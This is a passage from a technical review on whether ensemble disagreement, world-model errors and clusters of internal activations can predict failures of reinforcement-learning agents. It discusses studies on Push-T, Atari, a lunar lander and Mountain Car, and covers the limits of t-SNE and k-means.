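A large $U$ means that the outcome is hard to predict, not necessarily that it is dangerous. If every model correctly predicts that the robot will fall, the spread is zero. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto also trained agents to reach goals in mazes and found that value networks disagreed most at the edge of the region the agent could reach. The networks agreed on high values for goals well inside this region and on low values for goals far outside it. Disagreement would therefore miss goals at which the agent is certain to fail. A low value estimate would catch those, as long as the networks have learned that the goals are out of reach.

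### How many networks does it take?

An ensemble of $K$ agents takes $K$ times as much training as one agent, and scoring a state takes $K$ passes instead of one. With few members, the measured spread is only a rough estimate. If the members' outputs scatter like random draws from a normal distribution, the relative error of the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2(K-1)}$, which is 50% for three members, 35% for five and 7% for a hundred.

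Ni and colleagues tested how ensemble size affects agents that learn from a model's predictions instead of the real environment. Their method ends each imagined run when the ensemble's members disagree too much. Across 12 data sets from simulated walking and running robots, the agents' average score was 65.9 with 5 members, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. On three data sets from a robot hand, agents scored slightly lower with 20 members than with 5, but again scored highest with 100. These scores measure the agents' performance, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a larger ensemble would predict failures.

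Copying a very large model many times is not practical. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore trains a small separate ensemble on the internal states of one large model. This saves a great deal of computation, but all members receive the same internal states, so they cannot disagree about anything missing from those states.

### The five states and the shared error

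For the five-state table, the signal is the standard deviation of the three networks' estimates for going right.

| State | $Q$ for "right" | Standard deviation | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and easy | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 1% |
| B, common and beside a drop | 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 3% |
| C, rare and harmless | 7, 10, 4 | 2.45 | 1% |
| D, rare and dangerous | 5, 9, 1 | 3.27 | 60% |
| E, familiar-looking blind spot | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 90% |

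D has a larger spread than all three safe states, which gives 3 points. E ties with A and B, for half a point each, and has a smaller spread than C, for no points. The AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67, the same as for latent density. Counting votes instead lowers the AUROC to 3.5/6, because the harmless state C and the dangerous state D get the same split, with two networks preferring to go right and one preferring to go left.

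A short calculation explains why E goes unnoticed. Split each member's error into a part $b(s)$ that all members share and a part $e_i(s)$ that differs between them and averages out to zero:

$$Q_i(s) = Q_{\text{true}}(s) + b(s) + e_i(s).$$

Subtracting one member's estimate from another's cancels the shared part $b$, so the spread depends only on the $e_i$. If these are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the ensemble's average is $b^2 + \sigma^2/K$. Adding members shrinks the second term and gives a more precise estimate of $\sigma$, but it does not change $b$, which is the whole error in E.

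Real agents share more of their errors in some cases than in others. In Go, a transformer-based agent was vulnerable to an opponent trained against KataGo, so even networks with different designs can have the same blind spot. But the unsafe inputs that Corsi and colleagues mapped differed even between agents with the same design and training method, so comparing those agents' actions should expose many of these inputs.

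Researchers had already found both patterns in image classifiers. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network was right about 96% of the time, but when all ten agreed on an ordinary image, they were right 99.7% of the time.

Agreement between networks was much weaker evidence of a correct answer when images had been slightly altered. For each pair of networks, a formal verifier searched for a small change to a correctly classified image that would make both networks wrong. It found one in 49,978 of 108,000 searches across two collections of images, while the best of three faster search methods found only 27,703. Some of these shared errors would still show up as disagreement, because the two networks may give different wrong answers. In one example, one network classified an altered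 9 as a 2 and the other classified the same image as a 7.

### Finding disagreement by formal verification

Sampling states from a log can miss the places where agents differ most. In later work on agents, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, searched a whole region of inputs for the largest disagreement between each pair:

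$$\text{PDT}(N_i, N_j) = \max_{x \in \Psi}\, d\big(N_i(x), N_j(x)\big).$$

The pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) of two networks is the largest distance $d$ between their outputs for any input in the region $\Psi$. To find it, the method joins the two networks into one with a shared input. The verifier then checks whether any input in $\Psi$ makes the outputs differ by at least a trial value $\alpha$. If so, the method raises $\alpha$, and otherwise it lowers it, halving the remaining range each time. An agent's disagreement score is the average of its PDT values with all other agents. The method removes the quarter of the agents with the highest scores, recalculates the scores among those left, and repeats.

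Disagreement among trained networks might predict failure because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Amir and colleagues call this the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. They tested it on sets of 16 agents that had done well in training and then faced harder conditions. The agents balanced a pole on a moving cart, drove a car out of a valley or controlled how fast a computer sends data over the internet.

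| Task and new conditions | Agents that failed | Agents the method kept | Failing agents among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing on a longer, shifted platform | 11 of 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Driving to a more distant, higher flag | 4 of 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Internet traffic with heavy packet loss | 9 of 16 | 3 | 0 |

The probability of avoiding every failing agent by picking the same numbers at random is 1.8% in the first task, 18% in the second and 6% in the third, or about one in 5,000 for all three. Agents that disagreed less with the others generalised better. The pole-balancing result is the most informative because most of the agents failed there. If they had failed in the same way, they would have agreed, and the method would probably have removed the good agents instead.

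Amir and colleagues tested three simpler alternatives to the verifier, and each sometimes selected failing agents. For the first, they formed all 560 possible groups of three pole-balancing agents and calculated the variance of each group's outputs on 10,000 random inputs from the new region. The group with the lowest variance included a failing agent. Replacing the verifier with gradient-based search also left failing agents in the final selection for pole balancing and driving. Replacing it with 1,000 random inputs worked for pole balancing but sometimes kept failing agents in the other two tasks.

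Verification takes a lot of computation. Even with small networks, the pole-balancing task alone took 48,000 queries, some of which ran for hours. The method also searches for inputs, so it is not strictly attack-free, but it looks for differences between agents rather than for failures. Its scores rank whole agents over a region, so they help a team choose which agent to deploy but don't identify the states where that agent will fail.

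### Does disagreement track the errors of a world model?

Several researchers have used world models to compare disagreement with errors in individual situations. A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe after an action, so that the agent can compare plans without carrying them out. A large prediction error may lead the agent to choose a harmful plan, though the error is not itself a failure.

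The most detailed test is in *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026). It uses Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher shoves a T-shaped block across a surface. A pretrained image network with frozen weights turns each camera frame into a list of features. A smaller network, the predictor, uses the features of the last three frames, along with the pusher's position, velocity and actions, to predict the features of the next frame. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors that differed only in their starting weights and in the samples and order of their training data.

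Features have no physical units, so a small error in them may or may not matter for the block. Khan and Šiljak therefore trained another network to read the block's position from the features. They measured the distance in pixels between the predicted position and the true one in the simulator. For each condition they ran 200 rollouts, or sequences of steps from a given start, and paired every changed rollout with an unchanged one with the same start and actions.

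For predictions one step ahead in familiar conditions, disagreement was a fairly good guide to the physical error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56, on a scale from −1 to 1 like Kendall's $\tau$. Using disagreement to identify the worst quarter of predictions at each step gave an AUROC of 0.80. Part of this comes from movement, since the block is harder to predict when it moves a lot. Among predictions with the same amount of block movement, the correlation was still 0.41.

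A planner, however, needs to predict further ahead. It feeds the model's own predictions back in as inputs and receives no new camera frames. The correlation between disagreement and error fell to 0.22 by step 15 of such a rollout. Disagreement appears to predict error better when all steps are pooled, but only because both grow over time. A step counter ranked the errors equally well, just as a clock matched elaborate robot monitors in the tests by Li and colleagues.

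Khan and Šiljak built on two earlier studies. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined the recurrent world model used by Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images. They attached five one-step predictors to the model, measured how much the predicted distributions overlapped, and used the model to predict 50 steps in four simulated control tasks. For comparison, they carried out the same actions in the simulator.

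Disagreement began high when the model started from unfamiliar states, but it quickly fell to the level of familiar states while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, the model's tendency to drift back to situations that were common in its training, whatever would really happen. The model also overestimated future rewards, apparently because the common situations were mostly successful ones, and the low disagreement did not reveal this. The researchers selected the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, so disagreement would tend to fall afterwards anyway, but that would not explain why the position error kept growing.

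In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) used five predictors on top of a frozen image network for a simulated running robot, a set-up closer to the block-pushing experiment. Disagreement among the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in predicted features when states and actions were typical of a trained policy. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, no better than chance.

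| Study | What the error refers to | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | Body positions | Disagreement stays low while the error grows over 50 steps | Disagreement starts high and falls while the error grows |
| Vakalis | Image features | Correlation 0.68 | Correlation 0.03 with random actions |
| Khan and Šiljak | Block position | Correlation 0.56 after one step and 0.22 by step 15 | With unusual actions, the error is 2.6 times as large by step 10 and disagreement 1.2 times |

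All three studies found that disagreement predicts failure much less reliably away from the training data or far into an imagined future. Their results conflict on the attractor. In the block-pushing task, the ranking got worse while disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps. Vakalis found that predictions moved towards familiar features, but the results did not meet all the conditions she had set in advance for an attractor. The type of world model may explain the difference, since only Berger and colleagues measured disagreement in a recurrent one.

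The correlations also involve different kinds of error. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement ranked errors in features far better than errors in the block's position. A correlation with feature error, such as the 0.678 that Vakalis reports, may therefore overstate how well disagreement predicts physical errors.

In Vakalis's tests, adding a measure of unfamiliarity similar to latent density did not consistently improve the signal from disagreement. She used an equal mix of disagreement and distance from the training data, which ranked errors slightly better in the family of models on which she had developed it. She then applied the mix unchanged to two other families, where its correlations with the error were 0.756 and 0.388, compared with 0.776 and 0.417 for disagreement alone and 0.521 and 0.140 for distance alone.

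### When the world changes but the picture does not

A deployed agent can face two kinds of change. In an input shift, the agent observes something different, for example because the light has changed. In a dynamics shift, the world responds differently to the same action, for example because the floor has become slippery. Because $U(s,a)$ depends only on the state and the action, a dynamics shift can't affect it until the shift produces inputs that are unusual for the networks.

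Khan and Šiljak introduced several changes in the middle of a rollout. They gave the predictors real camera frames at every step, so the predictors' inputs could reflect the effects of each change. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the paired rollout without the change. The observed residual is the difference between the features a predictor expected and the features of the actual frame.

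| Change | Physical error | Observed residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of the block, at the moment of the shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | No real change | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became far worse while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. A disagreement threshold that flags 5% of undisturbed rollouts flagged only 2% of those on the slippery floor. Two steps after the shove, when the displaced block was clearly visible in the predictors' input, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level and the same threshold flagged 3% of rollouts. The harmless change of lighting raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did.

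Movement doesn't explain why disagreement fell on the slippery floor. Disagreement normally rises when the block moves further, and the block moved almost twice as far per step on that floor, so we would expect disagreement to rise. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with equal movement, the fall was larger.

They then looked for where the information gets lost. A simple classifier given the same three frames as the predictors distinguished the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77. The image features therefore contain at least some information about the change, although the classifier may have picked up the block's different path rather than the way it slides. Next they replaced the two older frames with copies of the newest, which removes all visible motion. The predictors' errors grew by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor, where accurate prediction depends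 on the block's motion. Replacing the older frames with frames from a different rollout raised the errors by 6% to 65%. The predictors evidently use what the older frames show but barely use how the block moved between them.

The training data may explain this. In Push-T the block normally moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action are nearly enough to predict the next frame. Friction was also the same in every training episode. A predictor could fit these data perfectly without learning anything about sliding.

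Khan and Šiljak argue from this that a more diverse ensemble would not help. Different starting weights change how the members extrapolate from the information they use, but if no member uses the block's motion, a change that appears only in that motion will not make them disagree. This is the shared error $b$, and here its cause can be identified. The argument is convincing for more members of the same kind, but less certain for members with different image networks or training objectives, because some of those might learn to use motion. Khan and Šiljak list that experiment as future work. They expect that training with varied friction would very likely fix this case, but the next change might affect something else that was constant in training.

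The experiment covers only one task and one type of world model, in a simulator without randomness. The three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model they imitate, and their errors on new data were more than twice as large. Better training would change the absolute level of disagreement and therefore the alarm rates. The comparison between paired rollouts is less sensitive to this, and the published model was also insensitive to motion. The network that reads the block's position also makes errors, but correcting for them raised the factor by which error grew on the slippery floor from 2.79 to 3.04.

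Other tests show that disagreement can respond to changed dynamics. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared nine detectors, including disagreement and the error in predicting the next state. In two tests that break the usual correlations, disagreement had detection scores of 0.81 and 0.91, and prediction error had 0.91 and 0.93. In a test that rescales the dynamics, disagreement scored 0.84 and prediction error 0.83. Prediction error was therefore clearly better in the first test and about equal in the other two. According to *OOD-RL-Bench*, disagreement also often rises when the dynamics shift, although it is not a complete measure of abnormality. The difference is probably because altered dynamics often carry an agent into states that look unusual to the networks, whereas a sliding block looks much like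 any other block in a single frame.

The observed residual measures prediction error directly, by comparing the prediction with what happened. At the moment of the shove, it flagged 85% of rollouts, while disagreement flagged 6%. It also requires only one network. However, it is available only after the agent has acted, so it can stop a robot that has begun to go wrong, but an engineer can't use it to identify beforehand which states to avoid.

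## Do clusters of internal states, or the boundaries between them, mark weak points?

The signals considered so far score each state separately. Cluster analysis sorts an agent's internal states into groups, so an engineer can examine a few dozen groups instead of many thousands of states. This saves effort if failures tend to occur together. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) maps passed and failed tests on three simple control tasks by their starting conditions. Most failures formed solid blocks, though some were isolated points. The blocks were in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms. But similar starting conditions may not produce similar activations, so these failures may be scattered across an agent's internal states.

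### From activations to a graph

Much of the later work builds on a procedure from Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*. They studied deep Q-networks, which estimate $Q$ for every action from screen images, on the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the trained agent play, and record the activations of its last hidden layer and its value estimates. They recorded 120,000 states per game, with 512 activations each.
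2. Reduce the activations to the 50 directions of greatest variation, then to two coordinates with t-SNE. This method, which Gleave and colleagues also used to plot their victims' activations, arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close.
3. Group the states by their two map coordinates and their value estimate, using k-means. This algorithm starts with $K$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Zahavy and colleagues also took into account the states just before and after each one, so that a cluster tends to cover an unbroken stretch of play.
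4. Count how often play moves from one cluster to another, and draw the clusters as a graph with arrows between them.

The number on the arrow from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\text{moves from } i \text{ to } j}{\text{moves from } i \text{ to any other cluster}}.$$

Zahavy and colleagues call the result a semi-aggregated Markov decision process, or SAMDP. To keep the graph readable, they delete arrows with a probability below 0.1. This makes sense for describing typical behaviour, but a failure that follows one in twenty visits to a cluster would disappear from the graph.

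The maps helped the researchers find weaknesses. In Breakout, the agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any. In Seaquest, it never went to the bottom of the screen and sometimes shot at the divers it was supposed to rescue. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The clusters helped organise the search, but the researchers had to recognise these flaws themselves by colouring the map with features they had chosen, such as the oxygen level, and looking at individual frames.

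Zahavy and colleagues selected the final graph from many candidates, and none of 10,000 graphs with random clusters scored better on any of their criteria. One criterion was how closely the values calculated from the graph matched the network's estimates. This criterion is counterproductive for finding blind spots, because a cluster whose rewards fall far short of the agent's estimates is a likely blind spot, and graphs with such gaps score worse.

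They also tested whether the graph could recognise a game that was going badly. They built it from 100 games and estimated one set of transition probabilities, $P^+$, from the highest-scoring games and another, $P^-$, from the lowest-scoring. In 60 new games, they stopped play as soon as the sequence of clusters $c_0, c_1, \dots$ was more likely under $P^-$:

$$\prod_t P^-_{c_t c_{t+1}} > \prod_t P^+_{c_t c_{t+1}}.$$

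Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, give the average scores:

| Game | All games | Games the rule did not stop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The games were new, so this does test prediction, and the rule evidently stopped games that scored below average. But its usefulness is hard to judge without knowing how many games it stopped and how early. A rule that stopped almost every game, or stopped bad games one step before they ended, could produce the same figures. The rule also wasn't compared with a simple baseline, such as stopping when the value estimate is low. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they identify are "impaired by the artifacts of the clustering method used".

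### Expected and unexpected failures of a lunar lander

ARLIN, a software toolkit from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, uses this procedure to search for vulnerabilities. For each cluster, it averages the agent's confidence (the probability of its preferred action), its predicted return and the reward it received. In *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (2023), Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues applied it to a publicly available agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They interpreted the averages, then looked at frames from three of the clusters.

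| Cluster | Averages | Interpretation | What the frames showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, start of flight | Low confidence, low predicted return | A difficult starting position | Not examined |
| 9, during flight | High confidence, low reward, predicted return near zero | A late correction | The craft moving left to get between the landing flags |
| 23, end of flight | Low predicted return, low reward | An expected failure | A crash into the ground |
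| 24, end of flight | High predicted return, low reward | An unexpected failure | The craft drifting off the screen |

Cluster 24 is the most interesting because it resembles blind spot E in the five-state table, where the agent also expects a good outcome and fails. The value estimate alone would not have flagged it. The low reward reveals the problem, but only after the failure, and the prediction error would reveal the same mismatch in a single flight. Clustering also groups similar cases, so an engineer can see that they belong together.

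An engineer could try to predict failures by finding the clusters from which flights often move into cluster 24, then checking whether new flights that pass through those clusters fail more often. Tapley and colleagues show how to draw the routes into a failure cluster, but they don't test whether these routes predict failure in new flights.

Their interpretation of confidence is also too flexible to warn of likely failures. Low confidence may mean that the agent had little training in a situation, that the situation is difficult, or that the choice of action doesn't matter. High confidence may mean that the situation is easy or very important. A team would have to decide in advance which of these to treat as dangerous.

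In MITRE's *Adversarial Tutorial*, interventions timed using the cluster graph brought the lander to a chosen failure cluster in 90% of trials. This is weak evidence that the graph shows where the agent is likely to fail, because the recorded data already contained those failures and the interventions overrode the agent's actions.

Other work uses clustering explicitly to sort or summarise recordings. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) groups recorded robot failures into named types, with a description and frequency for each. In *CODEX*, Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023) clustered the internal states of an agent with a world model to pick out the key events of an episode, but did not compare the clusters with failures.

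### Where small disturbances change the outcome

In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2024), Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues at MITRE later connected a map of an agent's activations to the effects of disturbances. Their agent played CyberStrike, a game in which it directs four hackers against a network of eight nodes, some of which defend others. They recorded 10,000 steps of play and used t-SNE to plot the activations in two dimensions. They then altered one component of the agent's observation at a time. If the agent's action changed, they played the game to the end and counted the opponent's surviving nodes.

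Disturbances in a dense part of the map rarely changed the final node count, while those in sparser parts more often left the opponent with more nodes. Bissey and colleagues suggest that the agent was more vulnerable in the sparse parts because it had trained less on those states. If so, this would be some of the most direct evidence that low latent density can warn of weak points.

However, the evidence is a coloured plot, without a correlation or an AUROC. Sparse areas of a t-SNE map also don't necessarily correspond to sparse areas of the latent space. t-SNE adjusts its scale around each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which evens out differences in density. Fitting a density model to the original 256 activations would be a better test.

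Time could also explain part of the pattern. The game starts in one corner of the map and ends in the opposite corner, so position on the map partly reflects how far the game has progressed. Disturbing the most influential component of the observation helped the agent in the first two steps and did the most harm at steps 10 and 15. The step number alone might therefore predict the harm about as well as the map does.

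The study's results also give a reason not to reuse one agent's map for another. Bissey and colleagues calculated disturbances meant to make an agent take a particular action. Disturbances calculated on the same agent succeeded 45.8% of the time for one deep Q-network and 2.3% for another. Those calculated on other agents never produced the intended action in either network. For agents trained with a different algorithm, success depended less on which agent was used to calculate the disturbances.

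### Testing a suspicion on Mountain Car

Clusters are more convincing evidence of a weak point if someone uses them to predict a mistake and then checks the prediction. Remman and Lekkas (2024) did this in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* for Mountain Car, where a car must climb a hill. If it is too slow to climb directly, it must first roll back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent loses one point per step and earns 100 for reaching the top, so a higher total means a faster climb.

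Remman and Lekkas ran the agent from 100 starting states spread evenly over positions and speeds. They recorded the 64 activations of its second-to-last layer, reduced them to 13 dimensions, and clustered segments of each run's path through this space. They then examined the states where the car has barely enough energy to climb directly, since a single wrong action there can force it to go back.

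Two runs began in the same cluster, with the agent accelerating right as if to drive straight to the goal, but in one of them it soon switched to accelerating left. Remman and Lekkas suspected that the agent had misjudged how much energy it had. When they restarted this run and forced only the first action to the left, the total reward rose from 17 to 22. In another run, the agent changed direction near the start, apparently without good reason. Forcing the first three actions to the right raised the reward from 37 to 41.

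The starting state was the same each time and the environment has no randomness, so the changed actions must have caused the improvement. The intervention also bears directly on whether the action was wrong. In the first run, with rewards not discounted, it shows that

$$Q^\pi(s,\text{left}) - Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) = 22 - 17 = 5,$$

so the agent could have gained five points by choosing differently once and then following its usual policy.

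It is less clear how much the clusters contributed. The researchers chose the region from their knowledge of the physics, and they concede that for such a simple task this knowledge alone could have revealed the mistakes. They also tested only two starting states. Showing that the clusters point to mistakes would require forcing different actions in randomly chosen states too and seeing how often that helps. The mistakes were also small, since the car reached the goal each time and the changes saved only four or five steps.

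The observation behind the first test could still help locate weak points. If runs that pass through the same cluster often end very differently, either the cluster mixes unlike states or small differences within it strongly affect the outcome. An engineer could rank clusters by how much their runs' returns vary, then test states from the clusters with the most variation.

### Cluster boundaries and decision boundaries

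The edge of a cluster is calculated differently from a decision boundary, where the agent switches from one action to another, so the two may not coincide.

In a deep Q-network, the last step is linear: $\hat Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h + c_a$, where $h$ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, and $w_a$ and $c_a$ are the weights and the constant for action $a$. The estimates for two actions $a$ and $a'$ are therefore equal where

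$$(w_a - w_{a'})\cdot h + c_a - c_{a'} = 0.$$

If k-means runs on the same activations, the boundary between clusters with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ consists of the points equally far from both:

$$2(\mu_1 - \mu_2)\cdot h = \lVert\mu_1\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_2\rVert^2.$$

The decision boundary and the boundary between clusters are both flat, but the decision boundary depends on the network's output weights, while the cluster boundary depends on where the recorded states lie. They coincide only by chance, or if training has grouped the activations by action. An engineer can calculate the distance to the decision boundary in the latent space without clusters, by dividing the difference between the two estimates, $\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a')$, by $\lVert w_a - w_{a'}\rVert$.

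In the five-state table, k-means with two clusters puts A, B and E in one and C and D in the other. The centres are at $z$ = 0.37 and 3.10, so the boundary is at 1.73. Suppose a state triggers the alarm when it is close to this boundary.

| State | $z$ | Distance to the boundary | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and easy | 0.2 | 1.53 | 1% |
| B, common and beside a drop | 0.5 | 1.23 | 3% |
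| C, rare and harmless | 3.0 | 1.27 | 1% |
| D, rare and dangerous | 3.2 | 1.47 | 60% |
| E, familiar-looking blind spot | 0.4 | 1.33 | 90% |

D and E are closer to the boundary than A but further from it than B and C, so the AUROC is 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than guessing. The boundary separates common states from rare ones, and the agent goes right on both sides of it.

Averages over the clusters don't help much either. If the five states are equally frequent, the average failure rate is 31.3% in the common cluster and 30.5% in the rare one. A team that knew these averages could not tell which cluster deserved more attention, because each cluster mixes safe states with a very dangerous one. Replacing each state's value estimate with its cluster's average gives an AUROC of 3.5/6, the same as using the estimates directly.

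*STACHE* instead measures the distance to a change of action. Of the two grid-world states, one had a region of only 2 states, compared with 16 for the other. In the state with the smaller region, moving the agent up by one cell makes it turn right rather than move forward. Elashkin and Grumberg also found states where the agent would turn into a wall if it faced another way, which ordinary evaluation had not revealed.

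To decide which states count as neighbours, the engineer describes each state by a list of features. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical features, such as position, plus one for each non-numerical feature that differs. The region is therefore exact only for the chosen description, and it may contain states that the agent could never reach. The method also needs meaningful features, so it isn't well suited to agents that see only pixels.

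In the taxi simulation, a half-trained agent drove away from its passenger, and the region for that decision contained only one state. The fully trained agent drove the right way, and its region contained 125 states. The better decision had the larger region here but the smaller one in the pickup example. Driving in one direction is appropriate in far more states than picking someone up, so an engineer would need to compare regions only for the same kind of action.

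### Directions in which the agent is unstable

For agents that see images, searching all the neighbouring states isn't feasible. Korkmaz calculates the direction in which a small change most weakens the agent's preference for its current action. If $a^*(s)$ is the preferred action in $s$, this direction is

$$v(s) = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\Big[\max_a \hat Q(s+\varepsilon w, a) - \hat Q\big(s+\varepsilon w, a^*(s)\big)\Big].$$

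The expression in brackets is how far the old favourite trails the new one after a step of length $\varepsilon$. In practice, she approximates the direction with a gradient $g$ calculated from the network's weights. Gradient-based attacks start with the same calculation, but she doesn't have to apply the change or run an episode. For a set $S$ of recorded states, she then finds the direction $G_S$ that their gradients have most in common.

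To compare two sets of states, she measures how well the common direction of one set $S'$ describes the gradients of another:

$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{\sum_{i\in S}(G_{S'}\cdot g_i)^2}{\sum_{i\in S}(G_S\cdot g_i)^2}.$$

A score of 1 means that the direction from $S'$ describes the gradients in $S$ as well as their own common direction does. Korkmaz compared states from ordinary games with states from other ordinary games, games under four kinds of attack, and games with five natural changes to the image, such as blurring or slight rotation.

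| Game | Further ordinary games | Under attack | With natural changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.69–0.95 | 0.14–0.91 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.10–0.39 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.24–0.44 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04–0.34 | 0.08–0.49 |

Agents have unstable directions even when nobody attacks them, and in three of the four games these directions are fairly consistent from one set of undisturbed runs to the next. But most disturbances change them considerably, so an engineer who measures them in undisturbed runs can't assume they will stay the same once the camera is blurred. In Pong, consistency was only 0.49 even for undisturbed runs, so a low score there is harder to interpret.

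These directions show which parts of the image can easily change the agent's choice. In Pong, they concentrate where the paddle moves. They don't show which states lead to a loss, and Korkmaz does not compare them with failures in individual states. The length of the gradient could be used to rank states, but it would flag states where the choice flips easily, whether or not the flip is harmful.

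### Boundaries that the method creates

Even if cluster boundaries marked weak points, an engineer would still have to know that the boundaries were real, because they can depend on the map, the number of clusters and chance.

t-SNE turns distances into probabilities of being neighbours. For a point $x_i$, the probability assigned to $x_j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_k - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}},$$

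where $\sigma_i$ sets the scale around that point. The method then moves points around on the plane until their probabilities there, calculated with a slightly different formula, match these as closely as possible.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to all squared distances doesn't change t-SNE's result. The constant multiplies every term in the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose there are two clusters, with points in the same cluster a distance of 1 apart and points in different clusters a distance of 2 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ and $\sqrt{104} \approx 10.20$. The distances between clusters are now only 1.5% larger than those within them, but t-SNE can still draw the same two clearly separated groups.

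Nearly identical data can also produce completely different t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues showed this by taking 200 points that were all equally far apart and changing the squared distances by about 1%. In another test, adding a single point at the centre of the data destroyed a map that had correctly shown two clusters. High-dimensional data are especially vulnerable because the distances between points tend to be similar. t-SNE reliably shows clusters that are compact and far apart, so the danger is greatest when the groups in the data are weak.

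A t-SNE map can hide outliers, which is a particular problem when looking for weak points. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point very far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. A rare state such as D could therefore end up among common ones. Zahavy and colleagues derived their clusters from the map, so this distortion affects those clusters directly. Bissey and colleagues clustered the original activations and used the map only for display, so the distortion affects the sparse areas in their plot but not their cluster boundaries.

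The number of clusters is often a matter of convenience. Zahavy and colleagues considered 15 to 25 because fewer were too simple and more were too cumbersome to analyse. Remman and Lekkas got 17 clusters from the original 64 activations and 42 after reducing them to 13 dimensions. They also chose one setting of the reduction method because its picture separated the data most clearly. *DISEIL* (2026), which clusters robot failures, warns that the three groups found in a block-pushing task are not a count of the ways the robot can fail. Its selection rule chose three most often, but the choice varied between rounds.

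The k-means centres start at random positions, so chance affects the result. Von Luxburg (2009) explains in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* that the result depends largely on how many centres start in each true cluster. If two start in one cluster and none in another, k-means may split the first and merge the second with a neighbour. Zahavy and colleagues therefore ran the clustering many times and kept the best result, but this doesn't show whether the other results had similar boundaries.

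A stability check measures this directly. In the version that von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, describes, one clusters several slightly different samples of the data and compares the results in pairs. For two clusterings $C$ and $C'$ of the same $n$ points, the distance is the share of points that change cluster:

$$d(C,C') = \min_{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i)\neq m(C'(x_i))\big].$$

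The minimum is over all ways $m$ of matching the labels, since the same cluster may be labelled "1" in one run and "2" in another. If a second run moved C into the cluster of A, B and E, one of five states would have changed and the distance would be 0.2. The instability is the average distance over all pairs of runs. It rises with the number of clusters even in data without structure, so one should compare it with the instability of scrambled data, in which each activation has been shuffled separately across states.

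For an agent, each sample should consist of whole episodes, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. The engineer should also repeat the entire procedure, including the t-SNE map, with a new random seed. The engineer could then see how often each state changes cluster and whether the states closest to a boundary stay closest to it.

A stable clustering can still be wrong. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with three groups, two of them close together. With $K = 2$, k-means merges the same two groups every time, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. The five-state boundary would probably be just as stable, because a wide gap separates $z$ = 0.5 from 3.0, but it ranks dangerous states worse than guessing does. After the stability check, a team would still have to freeze the clusters and compare them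 with failures found in new episodes.

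## Does steering tests toward unfamiliar states find more failures than random testing?

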